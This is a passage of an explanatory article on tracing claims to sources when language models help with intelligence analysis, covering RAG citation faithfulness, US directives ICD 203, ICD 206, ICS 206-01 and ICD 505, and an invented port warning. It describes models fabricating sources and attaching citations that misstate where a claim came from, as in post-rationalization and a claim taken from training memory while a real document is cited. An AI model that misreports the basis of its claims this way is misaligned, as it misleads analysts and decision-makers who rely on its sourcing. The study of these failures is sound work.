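# Tracing claims to their sources in AI-assisted intelligence and threat analysis

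## What does it mean to trace an intelligence claim to its source?

Intelligence analysis means drawing conclusions from incomplete and often secret information so that somebody else can act on them. Collectors run agents, intercept communications, photograph sites from above and gather published material. Analysts compare what the collectors send in, decide what it means and write it up. The US Central Intelligence Agency splits these jobs between two departments. The Directorate of Operations collects from human sources overseas. The Directorate of Analysis, according to AFIO, an association of former US intelligence officers, combines that raw reporting with material from other agencies and open sources into finished products for policymakers.

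Policymakers read the finished product and rarely see the raw material. Some sentences in the product pass on what a source reported, and others are judgments the analyst draws from information and assumptions. The two look much alike on the page, and readers can't tell from the wording whether a sentence is based on ten good reports or one bad one. The standard cautionary example is the US estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons. Its claims about biological weapons relied heavily on one informant, code-named Curveball, who had come to the Americans through a foreign intelligence service and was lying. The estimate did not make clear to its readers how much those claims depended on him.

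Tracing is meant to prevent this. Each claim, meaning a single statement that a reader can check or judge on its own, should have a record of the sources and steps it came from. This record is called claim-level provenance.

Language models make such a record harder to keep. These are programs that have learned, from a very large body of text, to continue a passage word by word, and analysts can now use them to search, summarise and draft. The intelligence staff of a US Air Force wing raise this problem as an open research question in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*. They consider quick summaries of everything the agencies know on a topic too useful to ignore, but note that a model may fabricate its sources and may give different outputs for identical inputs, and that nobody would trust a human analyst who did the same. Intelligence Community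 Directive 203, the US standard for analytic work, calls for traceability to underlying sources. The staff ask whether analysts can use such models and still comply with it, and the answer depends on where a model's sentences come from.

### Training memory and retrieval

A model can make many claims from its training alone, using what is called its training memory. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, but does not store the pages used to adjust them. A model trained on thousands of pages that say "Berlin is the capital of Germany" can repeat the fact, but it has no list of those pages. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers on generating text with evidence attached. It divides the methods into parametric ones, which rely on training memory, and non-parametric ones, which bring in outside sources when the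 model answers. It counts 126 non-parametric approaches and 25 parametric ones. Most of the parametric papers only measure how well existing models attribute claims drawn from training memory.

AI systems usually bring in outside sources through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents and places them in the model's input before it answers. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) used a simple version for their experiments in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They cut a collection of texts into passages of about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each question, a scoring formula called BM25 ranked the passages by the words they shared with the question, giving rare words more weight. Only the top five went into the model's input, with instructions to answer from those passages alone, end every sentence with one citation, and reply "I don't know"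 where the passages fell short.

A user can also paste in the documents directly, with no search, or the model can decide whether to look anything up. When a developer turns on web search for Google's Gemini models, for example, the model first decides whether a search would improve the answer. If so, it writes queries and reads the results; otherwise, it answers from what it already has.

A model given five retrieved passages about a port, and told to use only those passages, can still draw on what it learned in training about that port or about ports in general. A sentence in its answer can therefore come from the passages, from memory or from a mixture. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) points out that a model can produce identical text either way, so the wording does not show where the sentence came from.

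### How a citation comes to be attached

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, distinguish two methods by when the citation is added. In the first, the model writes the citation together with the sentence, choosing it based on the text so far and the passages in its input. *Citations*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, describes a feature of this kind. The software splits each supplied document into sentences, and the model writes its answer with markers in a fixed format. The software then converts each marker into a location, such as a character range in a plain text or a page range in a PDF, and returns the passage found there so that a reader can go straight to it.

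The other method compares the finished draft with the available evidence, then adds or checks citations. The tool described in Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* does this for any text, whether a machine or a person wrote it. The user supplies the text and up to 200 reference passages, which the tool calls "facts". The tool returns the passages that support each sentence and a score from 0 to 1 for the whole text. If the user raises the citation threshold, the tool returns fewer but stronger citations. It treats each sentence as a single claim and requires the passages to support all of it. In one of Google Cloud's examples, the sentence that *Titanic* starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet gets no citation, although Winslet was in the film.

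The tool has only a text and a set of passages, so it has no information about how the text was written. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) therefore call citations added afterwards unfaithful by design, because they cannot reflect how the model reached an answer that already existed. They add that a citation written with its sentence may reflect that process, but is not guaranteed to. Van Dort and Heuss examined the internal workings of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and found that its decision to cite depended heavily on shallow cues, such as whether a name in the question also appeared in the document. Such matching can run separately from the process that produces the answer, so even a citation written with the sentence may not reflect that process.

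Saxena and colleagues nonetheless recommend the second method for most high-stakes work because it cites more of the relevant sources. That advice is sensible for a reader who wants passages to check, but it doesn't help one who wants to know where the sentence came from. Citations usually look the same under both methods, with a small number at the end of the sentence.

### Four questions in the word "sourced"

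An analyst who calls a claim "sourced" may mean any of four things, and a claim can have one without the others.

**Does the source support the claim?** A source supports a claim if the cited passage, read by itself, backs it. Anyone with the passage can determine this by reading it, though not always quickly, because the claim and the passage may differ in only a single verb or date.

Van Dort and Heuss distinguish between whether a source *could* support a claim and whether it *caused* the claim. Wallat and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that is asked for the capital of Germany and has two documents, one stating that the capital is Berlin and another about Berlin's nightlife. If the model takes the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation correctly identifies where the answer came from. If the model already has the answer and then looks for a document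 that agrees, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization, it produces the same sentence with the same citation.

Khan and Bhuyan asked a model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and it named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then copied four words of that answer into another of the model's passages, the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

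Citation faithfulness means that the cited passage influenced the model as it produced the claim. Wallat and colleagues also require the passage to support the claim, but separating influence from support lets us identify which has failed. Their test for influence is useful under either definition. If someone changed the relevant information in the cited document, the model should write something different or use other evidence.

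Even when a cited passage supports a claim, it can matter whether the model drew the claim from that passage or found the passage afterward. The difference hardly matters for a single sentence when the reader has the passage open, but it does when an agency withdraws a report. Every claim that came from the report then needs another look, and faithful citations identify those claims. A claim from the model's training memory would have appeared without the report, and may reappear in the next draft with a new citation. A model that starts from an answer and looks for a match also has not weighed the passages that disagree. Human analysts do this too. Those who worked on Iraq began from the assumption that Saddam Hussein was hiding weapons, accepted reports that fitted it too readily, and explained away reports that did not.

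**Is the source credible?** Curveball's reports both supported and produced the claims about biological weapons, but the claims were false. Support and influence are relations between a claim and a text, and both can hold even when the source is lying. Judging credibility requires knowing who the source is, how it could know, what it stands to gain, and how often it has been right. Citation tools leave this to the user. Google Cloud's tool takes its "facts" as given. A user can label a passage with an author, but the tool only adds the label to the text it matches against, so a passage labelled "Wikipedia" supports the claim that Wikipedia names Toronto as the capital of Ontario. The tool doesn't check whether Wikipedia is right. In Anthropic's sample request, the developer supplies the statement "This is a trustworthy document" in a field for background on the document.

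**Are the sources independent of one another?** Circular reporting occurs when several reports look independent but come from one origin. As a hypothetical example, suppose an analyst starts at even odds that ships have left a port, and a report that they left is three times as likely if they did as if they did not. One report moves the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. A second, equally reliable and independent report moves them to 9 to 1, or 90%. If the second report merely copies the first, the odds should stay at 3 to 1, and an analyst who counts both is overconfident. Before the Iraq war, articles in the President's Daily Brief credited information to multiple sources without making clear that it rested very heavily on one of them.

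Checking each passage against the claim will never reveal that one passage was copied from another, because a faithful copy supports the claim just as well as the original. The analyst has to compare the sources with each other and ask where each got its information. Retrieval can make the problem worse, because a formula that ranks passages by shared words will score a copy about as high as its original and so tend to return both.

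### The port example

The following warning is invented, as are the documents behind it. A model receives six documents, A to F, about a port and drafts four sentences:

1. Dredging at the port stopped on 3 May [A].
2. Two survey ships left within a week [B][C].
3. The operator has lost its insurance [D].
4. We assess that the port will probably not reopen before winter [A][B].

Every sentence has a citation, and every cited document exists. Suppose we also know some facts that the reader of the warning can't see. The model took sentences 1 and 2 from the documents they cite, and those documents report what the sentences state. Document C copies document B. Document D reports only that the operator's insurance was under review, and the model produced sentence 3 from its training memory. The draft describes none of its sources.

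| Sentence | Does the source support it? | Did the source produce it? | Is the source credible? | Are the sources independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dredging stopped | Pass | Pass | Not shown | Does not arise: one source |
| 2. Ships left | Pass | Pass | Not shown | Fail: C copies B |
| 3. Insurance lost | Fail: "under review" only | Fail: training memory | Not shown for D; the real origin is unknown | Does not arise: one source |
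| 4. Not before winter | Partial: A and B offer reasons, not the conclusion | Cannot tell | Not shown | Not shown |

Sentence 1 is the strongest of the four, but its value still depends on what document A is. It would get the same marks for support and origin whether document A was a harbour master's log or an anonymous post. Sentence 2 rests on only one report, although its two citations make it look the best supported.

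Sentence 3 is harder to catch than an outright fabrication. A reader who looks for an invented document will fail to find it and grow suspicious. But Document D is real and discusses the right operator's insurance, so a hurried reader who glances at it may well be satisfied. The sentence may even be true, if the operator did lose its cover and the news was in the model's training data. But that news may have been from another year, or about another operator with a similar name. Nobody can find out from the draft, because the claim has no source document whose date could be checked or whose author could be questioned.

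Sentence 4 needs different treatment because it is a judgment. No document in the set could report that the port will stay shut until winter, so a tool that looks for a passage supporting the whole sentence should find none. The analyst has to ask instead whether the evidence is strong enough for the conclusion and which assumptions connect the two. Here they include assumptions about how quickly dredging can restart and whether ships can use the port without it. The word "reopen" also assumes that the port is closed, which none of the first three sentences states.

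A halt to dredging and the departure of two ships are weak grounds for predicting a closure of months, but an operator's lack of insurance would be strong grounds. If sentence 3, the insurance claim, influenced the forecast, the judgment rests partly on a claim with no traceable source, and readers couldn't tell this from its citations to A and B. The citations also don't show what was in documents E and F, which the draft never cites. Those documents may have been irrelevant, or one of them may have reported that the dredgers were due back in June.

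## What do intelligence sourcing rules require of an analyst?

The port warning, as drafted, would break the rules that US intelligence agencies work under. Those rules would require an analyst to describe document A, cite document B but not its copy (document C), and state the assumptions behind the forecast about winter. The rules grew out of the intelligence failure over Iraq.

### Why the rules exist

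The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons was a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment that carries the authority of all the US intelligence agencies. Curveball claimed to have worked as a chemical engineer for an Iraqi biological weapons programme, and his invented story became part of the case for the US-led invasion of 2003.

Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 in response to the estimate and to the agencies' failure to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Act created the post of Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the agencies through the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). It also requires ODNI to make somebody responsible for the quality of finished intelligence, which must be timely, objective, independent of politics and drawn from all available sources. The Act, as quoted by the Center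 for Ethics and the Rule of Law, also requires this intelligence to "employ the standards of proper analytic tradecraft", where tradecraft means an analyst's working methods. *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) traces Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203 to this demand.

Analytic standards existed before ICD 203. George H. W. Bush issued a set in 1976, when he was director of the CIA, as Jim Marchio of the National Intelligence University recalled at an ODNI-sponsored conference in 2020. The government began rating finished products against such standards only in 2006, according to the conference report, CENTRA Technology's *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards* (2020). ICD 203 followed in June 2007.

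### ICD 203: what an assessment should contain

The present directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), has had small amendments since, one of which requires annual training for analysts. It sets five analytic standards. Analysts must be objective, keep political preferences out of their judgments, deliver in time for the customer to act, use all the relevant information available, and follow nine tradecraft standards:

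1. Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods.
2. Express and explain uncertainty.
3. Keep information apart from assumptions and judgments.
4. Analyse alternatives.
5. Show relevance to the customer and address implications.
6. Argue clearly and logically.
7. Explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones, or that it does not.
8. Make accurate judgments.
9. Use visual material where it helps.

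Neil Wiley, then chair of the National Intelligence Council, told the 2020 conference that ICD 203 sets out the characteristics analysis should have and leaves open how to do it. The directive's wording supports his description, since products "shall" be consistent with the standards but most of the sentences explaining those standards use "should".

The standard on source quality addresses the failure in the Curveball case. A product should identify the sources behind its judgments and describe whatever affects their credibility. ODNI lists the information's accuracy, completeness and age, the technical aspects of its collection, and the chance that an adversary is hiding or planting something. It also lists the source's access, validation, motivation, possible bias and expertise. The port draft includes none of this information.

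Keeping information apart from assumptions and judgments depends on what counts as an assumption, which ICD 203 defines as a supposition that frames or supports an argument. Analysts should state an assumption outright when it is the linchpin of an argument or fills an important gap in the information, and should explain what happens to the judgment if the assumption turns out to be wrong. Where appropriate they should also name indicators, meaning developments that would change the judgment if somebody detected them. The fourth sentence of the port warning might then read:

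> We assess that large ships will probably be unable to use the port before winter. This assumes that the operator cannot restart dredging before the autumn and that large ships cannot use the channel without it. If either assumption is wrong, ships could return within weeks. The arrival of dredgers would be an early sign.

The uncertainty standard's table of likelihood terms defines "probably" as 55 to 80%. An analyst who also wants to express "high confidence" must do so in a separate sentence, because readers confuse the likelihood of an event with the analyst's confidence in the grounds for the judgment.

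The rewritten sentence is also less ambiguous than the original, in which "reopen" left readers to guess whether the port had closed. Under the standard on clear argument, language should be unambiguous and the main message should come first, so the forecast would move to the top of the warning. Relevant information and coherent reasoning should support every judgment, and the product should acknowledge significant information for and against it. If document F reported that the dredgers were due back in June, the analyst would have to mention it.

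Marcoci and colleagues tested how closely raters agree on whether a product meets these standards. They gave 15 raters a slightly simplified version of a scoring guide that ODNI's evaluators use, without the standard on change from earlier judgments. After two hours of training, each rater scored 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Agreement was measured with the intraclass correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as raters agree more. For a single rater it was 0.366, which counts as poor. Averaging the scores of three raters raised it to 0.608, just inside the range that counts as good, and averaging all 15 raised it to 0.897. Leaving out the standard on visual material raised the three-rater figure to 0.759. The raters were graduate students and graduates in the humanities with experience of marking essays, so professional evaluators might do better. But each problem came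 with all the information needed to solve it, and Marcoci and colleagues expect real problems to be harder. They recommend using at least three raters.

Both sides in a public dispute over an intelligence assessment can appeal to the same nine standards in ICD 203. In July 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, condemned an earlier assessment as part of a conspiracy. The CIA had released its own review of that assessment shortly before. The reviewers had some concerns about speed and sourcing but found the assessment consistent with ICD 203, according to an opinion column in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Tulsi Gabbard abandoned intelligence standards with Obama treason allegation* (2025). In early 2026 the CIA retracted or revised 19 reports, saying this would remove bias and restore objectivity. It released three of them in redacted form, and several former officials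 who read those three saw no fundamental flaws in tradecraft. *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, a commentary in The Contrarian, supports their view.

A product can also meet the standards and still be wrong. In *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, Riehle (2025) examines three tests that agencies have used: compliance with tradecraft standards, accuracy, and influence on a decision. He finds none of them perfect. At the 2020 conference, Marchio reported that some people inside the agencies feared the standards had become a box-checking exercise.

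### ICD 206: what goes in the notes

ICD 203 leaves the details of sourcing to a companion directive, ICD 206. The current version, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, replaced one from October 2007. It covers types of product based mainly on intelligence reports, diplomatic reports or public information, and each agency nominates its own product types for a central list. The sourcing should let readers judge the quality and scope of the sources, and find and retrieve them, but it need not list every source.

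The basic device is the source reference citation, a numbered endnote. Analysts must supply one when the text cites a source directly, with words such as "according to", or when a specific aspect of the analysis depends on a source. Such aspects include judgments, estimates, alternative views and levels of confidence. The stoppage of dredging, for example, needs a note mainly because the forecast about winter depends on it.

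A reader who opens the source should be able to see why it is relevant. If two sources make sense only together, for instance, the text has to explain the connection. Document D would fail because a reader who looked there for the operator's loss of insurance would find only a review.

The note should also refer to the most original source that presents the information in a form fit for analysis. Following this rule removes a good deal of circular reporting. The port analyst would cite document B for the survey ships and leave out document C. But the analyst must first notice that C is a copy, and ICD 206 has no procedure for detecting copies.

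Each endnote has a fixed set of elements, starting with a portion marking that gives the classification of the note itself. It then lists the originator or publisher, an identifier precise enough to retrieve the source, the title, the date and any page number. If a web page's publication date is unknown, the analyst gives the date of access. The note also records the classification of the information taken from the source and of the whole source. The last element is the source descriptor, a short account of what makes the individual source more or less credible. Under the directive, the descriptor should preferably appear in the main text, in which case the analyst may leave it out of the note.

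Suppose document A is a log that the harbour master publishes online. The endnote for the first sentence of the port warning, "Dredging at the port stopped on 3 May", could look like this, with (U) for unclassified:

> 1. (U) Port Authority, Office of the Harbour Master; HM-2026-124; (U) *Harbour Master's Daily Log*; 4 May 2026; p. 2; extracted information: UNCLASSIFIED; source document: UNCLASSIFIED. (U) Source descriptor: The duty officer writes this official log each morning about the day before and can see the dredging area from the control tower. The entry reports that dredging stopped and gives no reason. The port authority earns fees from visiting ships and may wish to play down a long stoppage. We have no independent confirmation.

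Suppose instead that document A is a post on a shipping forum. The formal elements would change little, apart from the publisher and the title. The descriptor would change completely:

> (U) Source descriptor: The source is an anonymous post from a two-day-old account. We do not know who wrote it or whether the author could see the dredgers.

Only the descriptor gives readers a reason to trust one version of document A more than the other.

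Analysts may write their own descriptors for public sources. For intelligence and diplomatic reports, they must use the descriptor in the report, and if they change it substantially they must say so and explain why. This stops an analyst from making an informant sound more reliable, without saying so, when the collectors described him as untested. It also passes on any mistake the collectors made, so a descriptor of Curveball would have been no more accurate than what his handlers knew and wrote down.

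#### The sources taken together

A source summary statement describes the whole body of sources behind a product. It should cover their strengths and weaknesses, name those that matter most to the key judgments, and explain which ones conflict or corroborate one another in a meaningful way. For the port it might read:

> This assessment rests mainly on one official log. A single report describes the departure of two survey ships, and a second report repeats it without adding confirmation. We have no reliable information on the operator's insurance or plans.

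An honest source summary in the 2002 estimate would have had to disclose the estimate's dependence on Curveball. ODNI "strongly" encourages these summaries but does not require them. Marchio told the 2020 conference that the agencies disagree about how much of the work behind a product to disclose, and about whether to include source summaries at all. Leaving them optional seems to be a weakness, because a reader can check twenty sound endnotes without seeing that eighteen of them lead back to one man.

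Analysts may add appended reference citations for material that gives background or further reading but does not affect any specific part of the analysis. Each citation needs a short explanation of why it is there. Analysts may not include citations just to show how widely they searched, so the port analyst could not list documents E and F for that reason alone. The rule keeps the notes short, but it also means that readers of the finished product cannot tell what the analyst consulted and set aside.

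#### Secrecy, retention and haste

Sourcing information must not reveal more than the product's classification allows. Analysts can omit parts of a source note if someone with the right access can still find the source. When an agency releases a product to the public, it removes all sourcing information.

An agency that relies on a source that may change or disappear must keep a record of it for at least one year. ODNI's examples are an internet posting, an analyst's phone conversation and the transcript of a chat session. If the product has a stated time horizon, as National Intelligence Estimates do, the agency keeps the source information for that period or for five years, whichever is shorter. The one-year minimum can run out before an inquiry finishes. The inquiries into the Iraq intelligence were still reporting in 2004, and by then an agency could have thrown away the web pages behind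 an ordinary product of October 2002. The agency must keep the product itself for longer, with all its sourcing, as a document of record.

In a crisis or a fast-moving military operation, an agency may send out a product without full sourcing. It must reissue the product with the sourcing as soon as feasible and within 30 days. The readers who most need to know how good the sources are may have acted before the sourcing arrives. An agency can also apply in writing to exempt a whole type of product from particular provisions if mission demands will consistently prevent compliance.

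### Grading sources with a letter and a number

Source descriptors are written in prose, but many military and police organisations use a quicker system, the Admiralty Code, also known as the NATO system. An officer who receives a report gives it a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information. The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed the code during the Second World War, according to *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025).

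| Source reliability | Information credibility |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: completely credible |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The letter reflects the source's record, and the number reflects the particular report. Pangea Research's *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System* explains that a B2 report comes from a source with a strong record and fits other reporting, but nobody has independently confirmed it. The harbour master's log might get a B2. The anonymous forum post would be an F6 if nothing else were known about dredging at the port. The top credibility grade, 1, requires confirmation by other sources, so an officer who missed that document C copies document B might wrongly give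 that grade to the story about the survey ships.

Officers should assign the letter and the number independently, because a good source can pass on a bad rumour. In practice they mostly don't. In work from 1968 cited by Kelly and colleagues, Baker and colleagues found that most reports got matching grades, such as A1, B2 or C3. If nearly all reports are graded this way, the number adds little to the letter.

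Readers of the grades are inconsistent too. In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, Samet (1975) gave US Army captains two tasks. In the first, they read two reports with different grades, each warning of an attack on a different camp, and picked the more likely target. In the second, they assigned a probability to each grade separately. A captain who chose the camp with the A3 report over the one with the C1 report should have given A3 the higher probability. In a third of cases, captains instead gave the two grades equal probabilities or rated the other grade higher, and the vast majority did so at least once.

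Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, tested whether analysts interpret the same grade consistently. In two small experiments with 57 participants in total, analysts estimated how likely information with a given grade was to be accurate, then did so again later. Their estimates seemed more consistent when the letter and number agreed, as in A1 or E5, than when they conflicted, as in A5 or E1. This is plausible, since mixed signals are hard to combine.

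That result did not hold up well in a larger study, which Mandel and two of the same colleagues ran with Kelly because they had come to suspect their scoring method. The method tended to give smaller errors when both answers were near an end of the scale, as answers about A1 and E5 usually are. In the new study, 74 analysts (52 Canadian and 22 British) each saw six grades with no report attached. They used 100-point sliders to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each grade would be, and how likely they would be to use it. They answered every question twice except the one on trustworthiness. Under the new score, which mildly penalised extreme answers instead, the analysts were least consistent on matching grades such as A1 and E5 and most consistent on those in between, such as A3 or C1.

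When Kelly and colleagues applied the new score to the 2023 data, the average error was 0.30 for matching grades, 0.23 for opposed grades and 0.20 for those in between, where 0 means that an analyst gave the same answer both times. It is fairer to compare the opposed grades with C3, a matching grade in the middle of the scale. C3's error was 0.16, against 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1, and only the difference from E1 was statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence on mixed grades inconclusive. Analysts gave inconsistent answers under either method, and in the 2025 study they did so within a single online session.

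That study also showed that the wording of a question can change which report people rate higher. Analysts rated E1 information, which is credible but from an unreliable source, as more likely to be accurate than A5 information, but they rated A5 as more trustworthy. A group of 175 members of the public, most of whom had never seen the scales, gave broadly similar ratings and also rated A5 as more trustworthy. So training in the code, where analysts had any, did not obviously change how they interpreted it. Real reports come with content and context, which might make people's interpretations more consistent or less so.

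There are proposals to replace the code. *Redesigning Intelligence Grading for 21st Century Threats* (Burckhardt-Bedeau, 2025) argues that it lacks the detail to deal with deepfakes and online disinformation. A written descriptor has one clear advantage over a grade such as "B2": it can describe a source's possible motive. An analyst who reads that a source "may wish to play down a long stoppage" can decide whether that motive matters for the question at hand.

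### British and law-enforcement standards

Britain drew a similar lesson from Iraq but wrote less of it into law. The Butler Report of 2004, on the intelligence behind the invasion, led to the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment. Phillip Gregory of the UK Intelligence Assessment Academy told the 2020 conference that one paragraph of government text defines the job. By 2018 the office had established Common Analytical Standards for about a dozen organisations with roughly 1,200 analysts. Evaluation boards of leaders and senior analysts give feedback on how well products meet the standards. According to CENTRA Technology, the British standards resemble the American ones but do not copy ICD 203 word for word, and agencies can build on them to suit their own work.

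Police analysts, unlike most intelligence officers, have defence lawyers among their readers. IALEIA's *Intelligence Analysis Standards* (2026), the third edition of a guide from the International Association of Law Enforcement Intelligence Analysts, is not legally binding but covers much of the same material as the US directives. It requires analysts to evaluate the reliability of a source and the validity of the information it provides. They must label opinions and keep them out of the factual part of a report. This is stricter than ICD 203, which allows facts and judgments in the same paragraph if readers can tell them apart. Analysts must also include any evidence they find that tends to clear a suspect.

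The guide also covers some things that ICD 206 does not. An analyst who discovers after releasing a product that the information behind it was inaccurate should make every reasonable effort to tell recipients that the product has been withdrawn. Analysts must document their reasoning so that others can trace how they reached a decision. Work done with AI requires a record of where the data came from and how it changed, and others must be able to reproduce and audit the result. IALEIA also expects analysts to be able to appear as witnesses, who must "explain and defend the material they present".

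### An author who can be questioned

The courtroom makes plain an assumption that runs through all these rules. Somebody read the sources, drew the conclusions and can answer for both.

ICD 206 requires a note where analysis "depends on" a source. A colleague can open the source and confirm that it supports the sentence, but only the author can know whether it played a part in the reasoning. The duty to cite therefore presupposes something close to citation faithfulness, as in the port example, but the directive has no test for it and hardly needed one when every author was a person. The ICD 203 standard on assumptions likewise relies on analysts to notice their own assumptions, which people do imperfectly, as the work on Iraq showed.

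The rules about records rest on the same assumption. Under ICD 206, an agency keeps the finished product and, for a time, the sources that might disappear. It need not record the steps between them, because those steps took place in the mind of an analyst who could describe them later. Other services rely less on memory. Australian officials told the 2020 conference that their analytic process and the related digital material can be audited for years. Australian analytic branches also evaluate their key judgments after a year and defend that evaluation to a senior manager.

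The 30-day rule lets an analyst issue an urgent warning and add the endnotes within 30 days. A human analyst who adds them a week later is usually citing documents that he or she had already read. If a model drafted the warning from its training memory, someone would have to search for documents that fit the finished sentences. Both sets of endnotes would meet the deadline and be in the correct form.

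Human authors also fall short of this ideal. They cite reports they have only skimmed and forget where they learned things. CENTRA Technology notes that customers expect analysts to have read and understood everything available, even when the quantity makes that impossible. But a manager can ask an analyst whether she read document D, and she can go back to it and admit that it mentions only a review. Participants at the conference saw that AI would strain this arrangement. They thought analysts would have to be able to take an AI-assisted analysis apart and explain it to the customer, which might require intimate knowledge of the algorithms. Pangea Research's *Sourcing for OSINT* points out that neither ICD 203 nor ICD 206 explains how to document the use of an AI tool. A later standard, ICS 206-01, does so for open-source work.

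## What do the rules say about material produced by AI?

Two ODNI documents deal with AI directly. Intelligence Community Standard (ICS) 206-01, dated 2 December 2024, covers how analysts cite public and commercial information, including what AI tools produce from it, and calls for analysts to identify the tool. Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 505, dated 17 January 2025, governs the AI systems that agencies build, buy or use, and calls for agencies to tell recipients when AI was involved. Neither document clearly requires anyone to show where a particular AI-written sentence came from.

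### ICS 206-01: citing the tool

ICS 206-01 applies the sourcing rules of ICD 206 to open sources. ODNI first issued it in 2017. That version did not mention AI and, according to Federal News Network, was not public. The 2024 version is unclassified, so companies and universities can also use it. Bob Wilkinson, a retired Army intelligence officer who trains open-source analysts, told the network that this version applies to open-source reports and all-source analysis across all the agencies.

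The standard distinguishes publicly available information, such as a news article, from commercially available information, such as a satellite image for sale. Open-source intelligence is what analysts produce from only these two kinds of information to answer an intelligence question. According to Pangea Research, the sourcing required depends on the product. A full assessment needs citations that describe the quality of each source, while a daily media digest only needs to identify each item's source. A model's summary of secret reports fits none of these categories, so the standard's instructions on AI do not obviously apply to it.

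In *ICS 206–01*, Zubic draws from the standard a checklist of what an analyst has to record about an AI tool. It includes the tool's name, version and relevant settings, the origin of its training data, and measures of its performance such as precision and recall. Pangea Research adds the prompt, because the same model can give a materially different answer to a differently worded request. Pangea Research also compares the tool to a human source, matching its training data to the source's access, its accuracy rate to the source's track record, and its known biases and failures to the source's limitations.

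Precision and recall suit an image-recognition system better than a language model. Suppose an image-recognition system searches satellite pictures of the port for survey ships. Its precision is the share of its detections that are right, and its recall is the share of the ships present that it finds. If precision is 90% and recall is 60%, a reader can take a detection fairly seriously but should give little weight to a picture in which the system finds no ships. A language model gives many kinds of answers. It may be accurate about the history of a port and unreliable about last week's insurance news, and a single figure would hide the difference.

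#### The sample descriptor

Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, on the website of the software company Babel Street, quotes the standard's sample source descriptor for a generative tool. The descriptor names an invented platform, TalkXYZ, and includes the prompt, a request for a formal report on Beijing and its history with citations from *National Geographic*.

As a source descriptor, this is thin, because it gives no reason to trust or doubt the platform. Another sample, for a think tank's website, does much better. It notes that guest authors produce original research but often write from the think tank's policy position, so a reader knows which way to discount what they write. A reader of the TalkXYZ descriptor can't tell whether the platform searched the magazine or produced the citations from training memory, or whether anybody opened them. The descriptor is only one part of a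 citation, and the version and performance figures may appear in the other parts. But even a full set of these details leaves the main problem unsolved, as the port warning shows. An analyst who wanted to be thorough might write:

> (U) Source descriptor: We used the PortChat platform, version 4.1, on 6 May 2026, with this prompt: "Using documents A to F, write a four-sentence warning about the port. Cite a document for every sentence." In the developer's tests, the cited document supported 92% of the platform's sentences.

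The platform and the figure are invented. The descriptor is truthful and more detailed than the official sample, but it applies equally to all four sentences, so the sound one about dredging gets the same note as the unsupported one about the operator's insurance. If each sentence independently had a 92% chance of being supported, there would be about a 28% chance (1 − 0.92⁴) that at least one was unsupported. A reader could work that out, but not which sentence to doubt.

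Recording the prompt is still worthwhile. If the analyst had asked the model to "explain why the port will stay shut until winter", a reader could see that the forecast was in the question. A colleague could also rerun the prompt, but if the insurance claim appeared again, that would show only that the model tends to produce it.

#### Data that passed through other hands

ICS 206-01 sets stricter requirements for citing data vendors. According to Pangea Research, when a provider is not the original source, the citation should include who owns or created the original data, where it is hosted, and what the provider added or changed. For instance, a commercial platform may collect social media posts from several networks, add locations and sentiment scores, and sell the result as one feed. Each step can introduce errors or remove context.

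This rule could reveal copying that the citations in the port warning hide. If document C came from a shipping-news service and the analyst had to name the original source of its story about the survey ships, the analyst would name document B. Readers would then see that both citations lead to one report. The rule works only if the provider discloses its sources, and some do not.

Much like such a vendor, a language model that rewrites six documents takes material from others, changes the wording, combines it and passes it on under its own name. If analysts applied the vendor rule to each sentence a model wrote, they would have to name the original document and describe any change, such as "under review" becoming "lost". The sample descriptor for TalkXYZ does not require either.

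The standard also directs analysts to cite the most stable location available for a source, and it keeps ICD 206's one-year rule for sources that may change. A model's answer seems to fall under that rule. Another run may produce a different answer, and the developer may withdraw the version that was used, so keeping only the prompt would not preserve the original answer.

ODNI considered the standard unfinished. Jason Barrett, the intelligence community's executive for open-source work, called it "the first of several updates" in an interview for GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*.

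### ICD 505: telling the reader that AI was involved

ODNI's directive on AI, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is mainly about management. It creates a chief AI officer for the intelligence community and one in each agency, and sets rules for testing, audits and privacy. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed it three days before the change of administration. A later technical amendment reflects President Trump's January 2025 orders against government diversity programmes.

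Four of its provisions are relevant to sourcing. Under the first, intelligence personnel "remain responsible and accountable for the analysis, decisions, and outcomes" that they derive from AI, so an analyst who sends out the insurance claim is responsible for it even if it came from the model. They must also be able to challenge, reject or replace what an AI system recommends.

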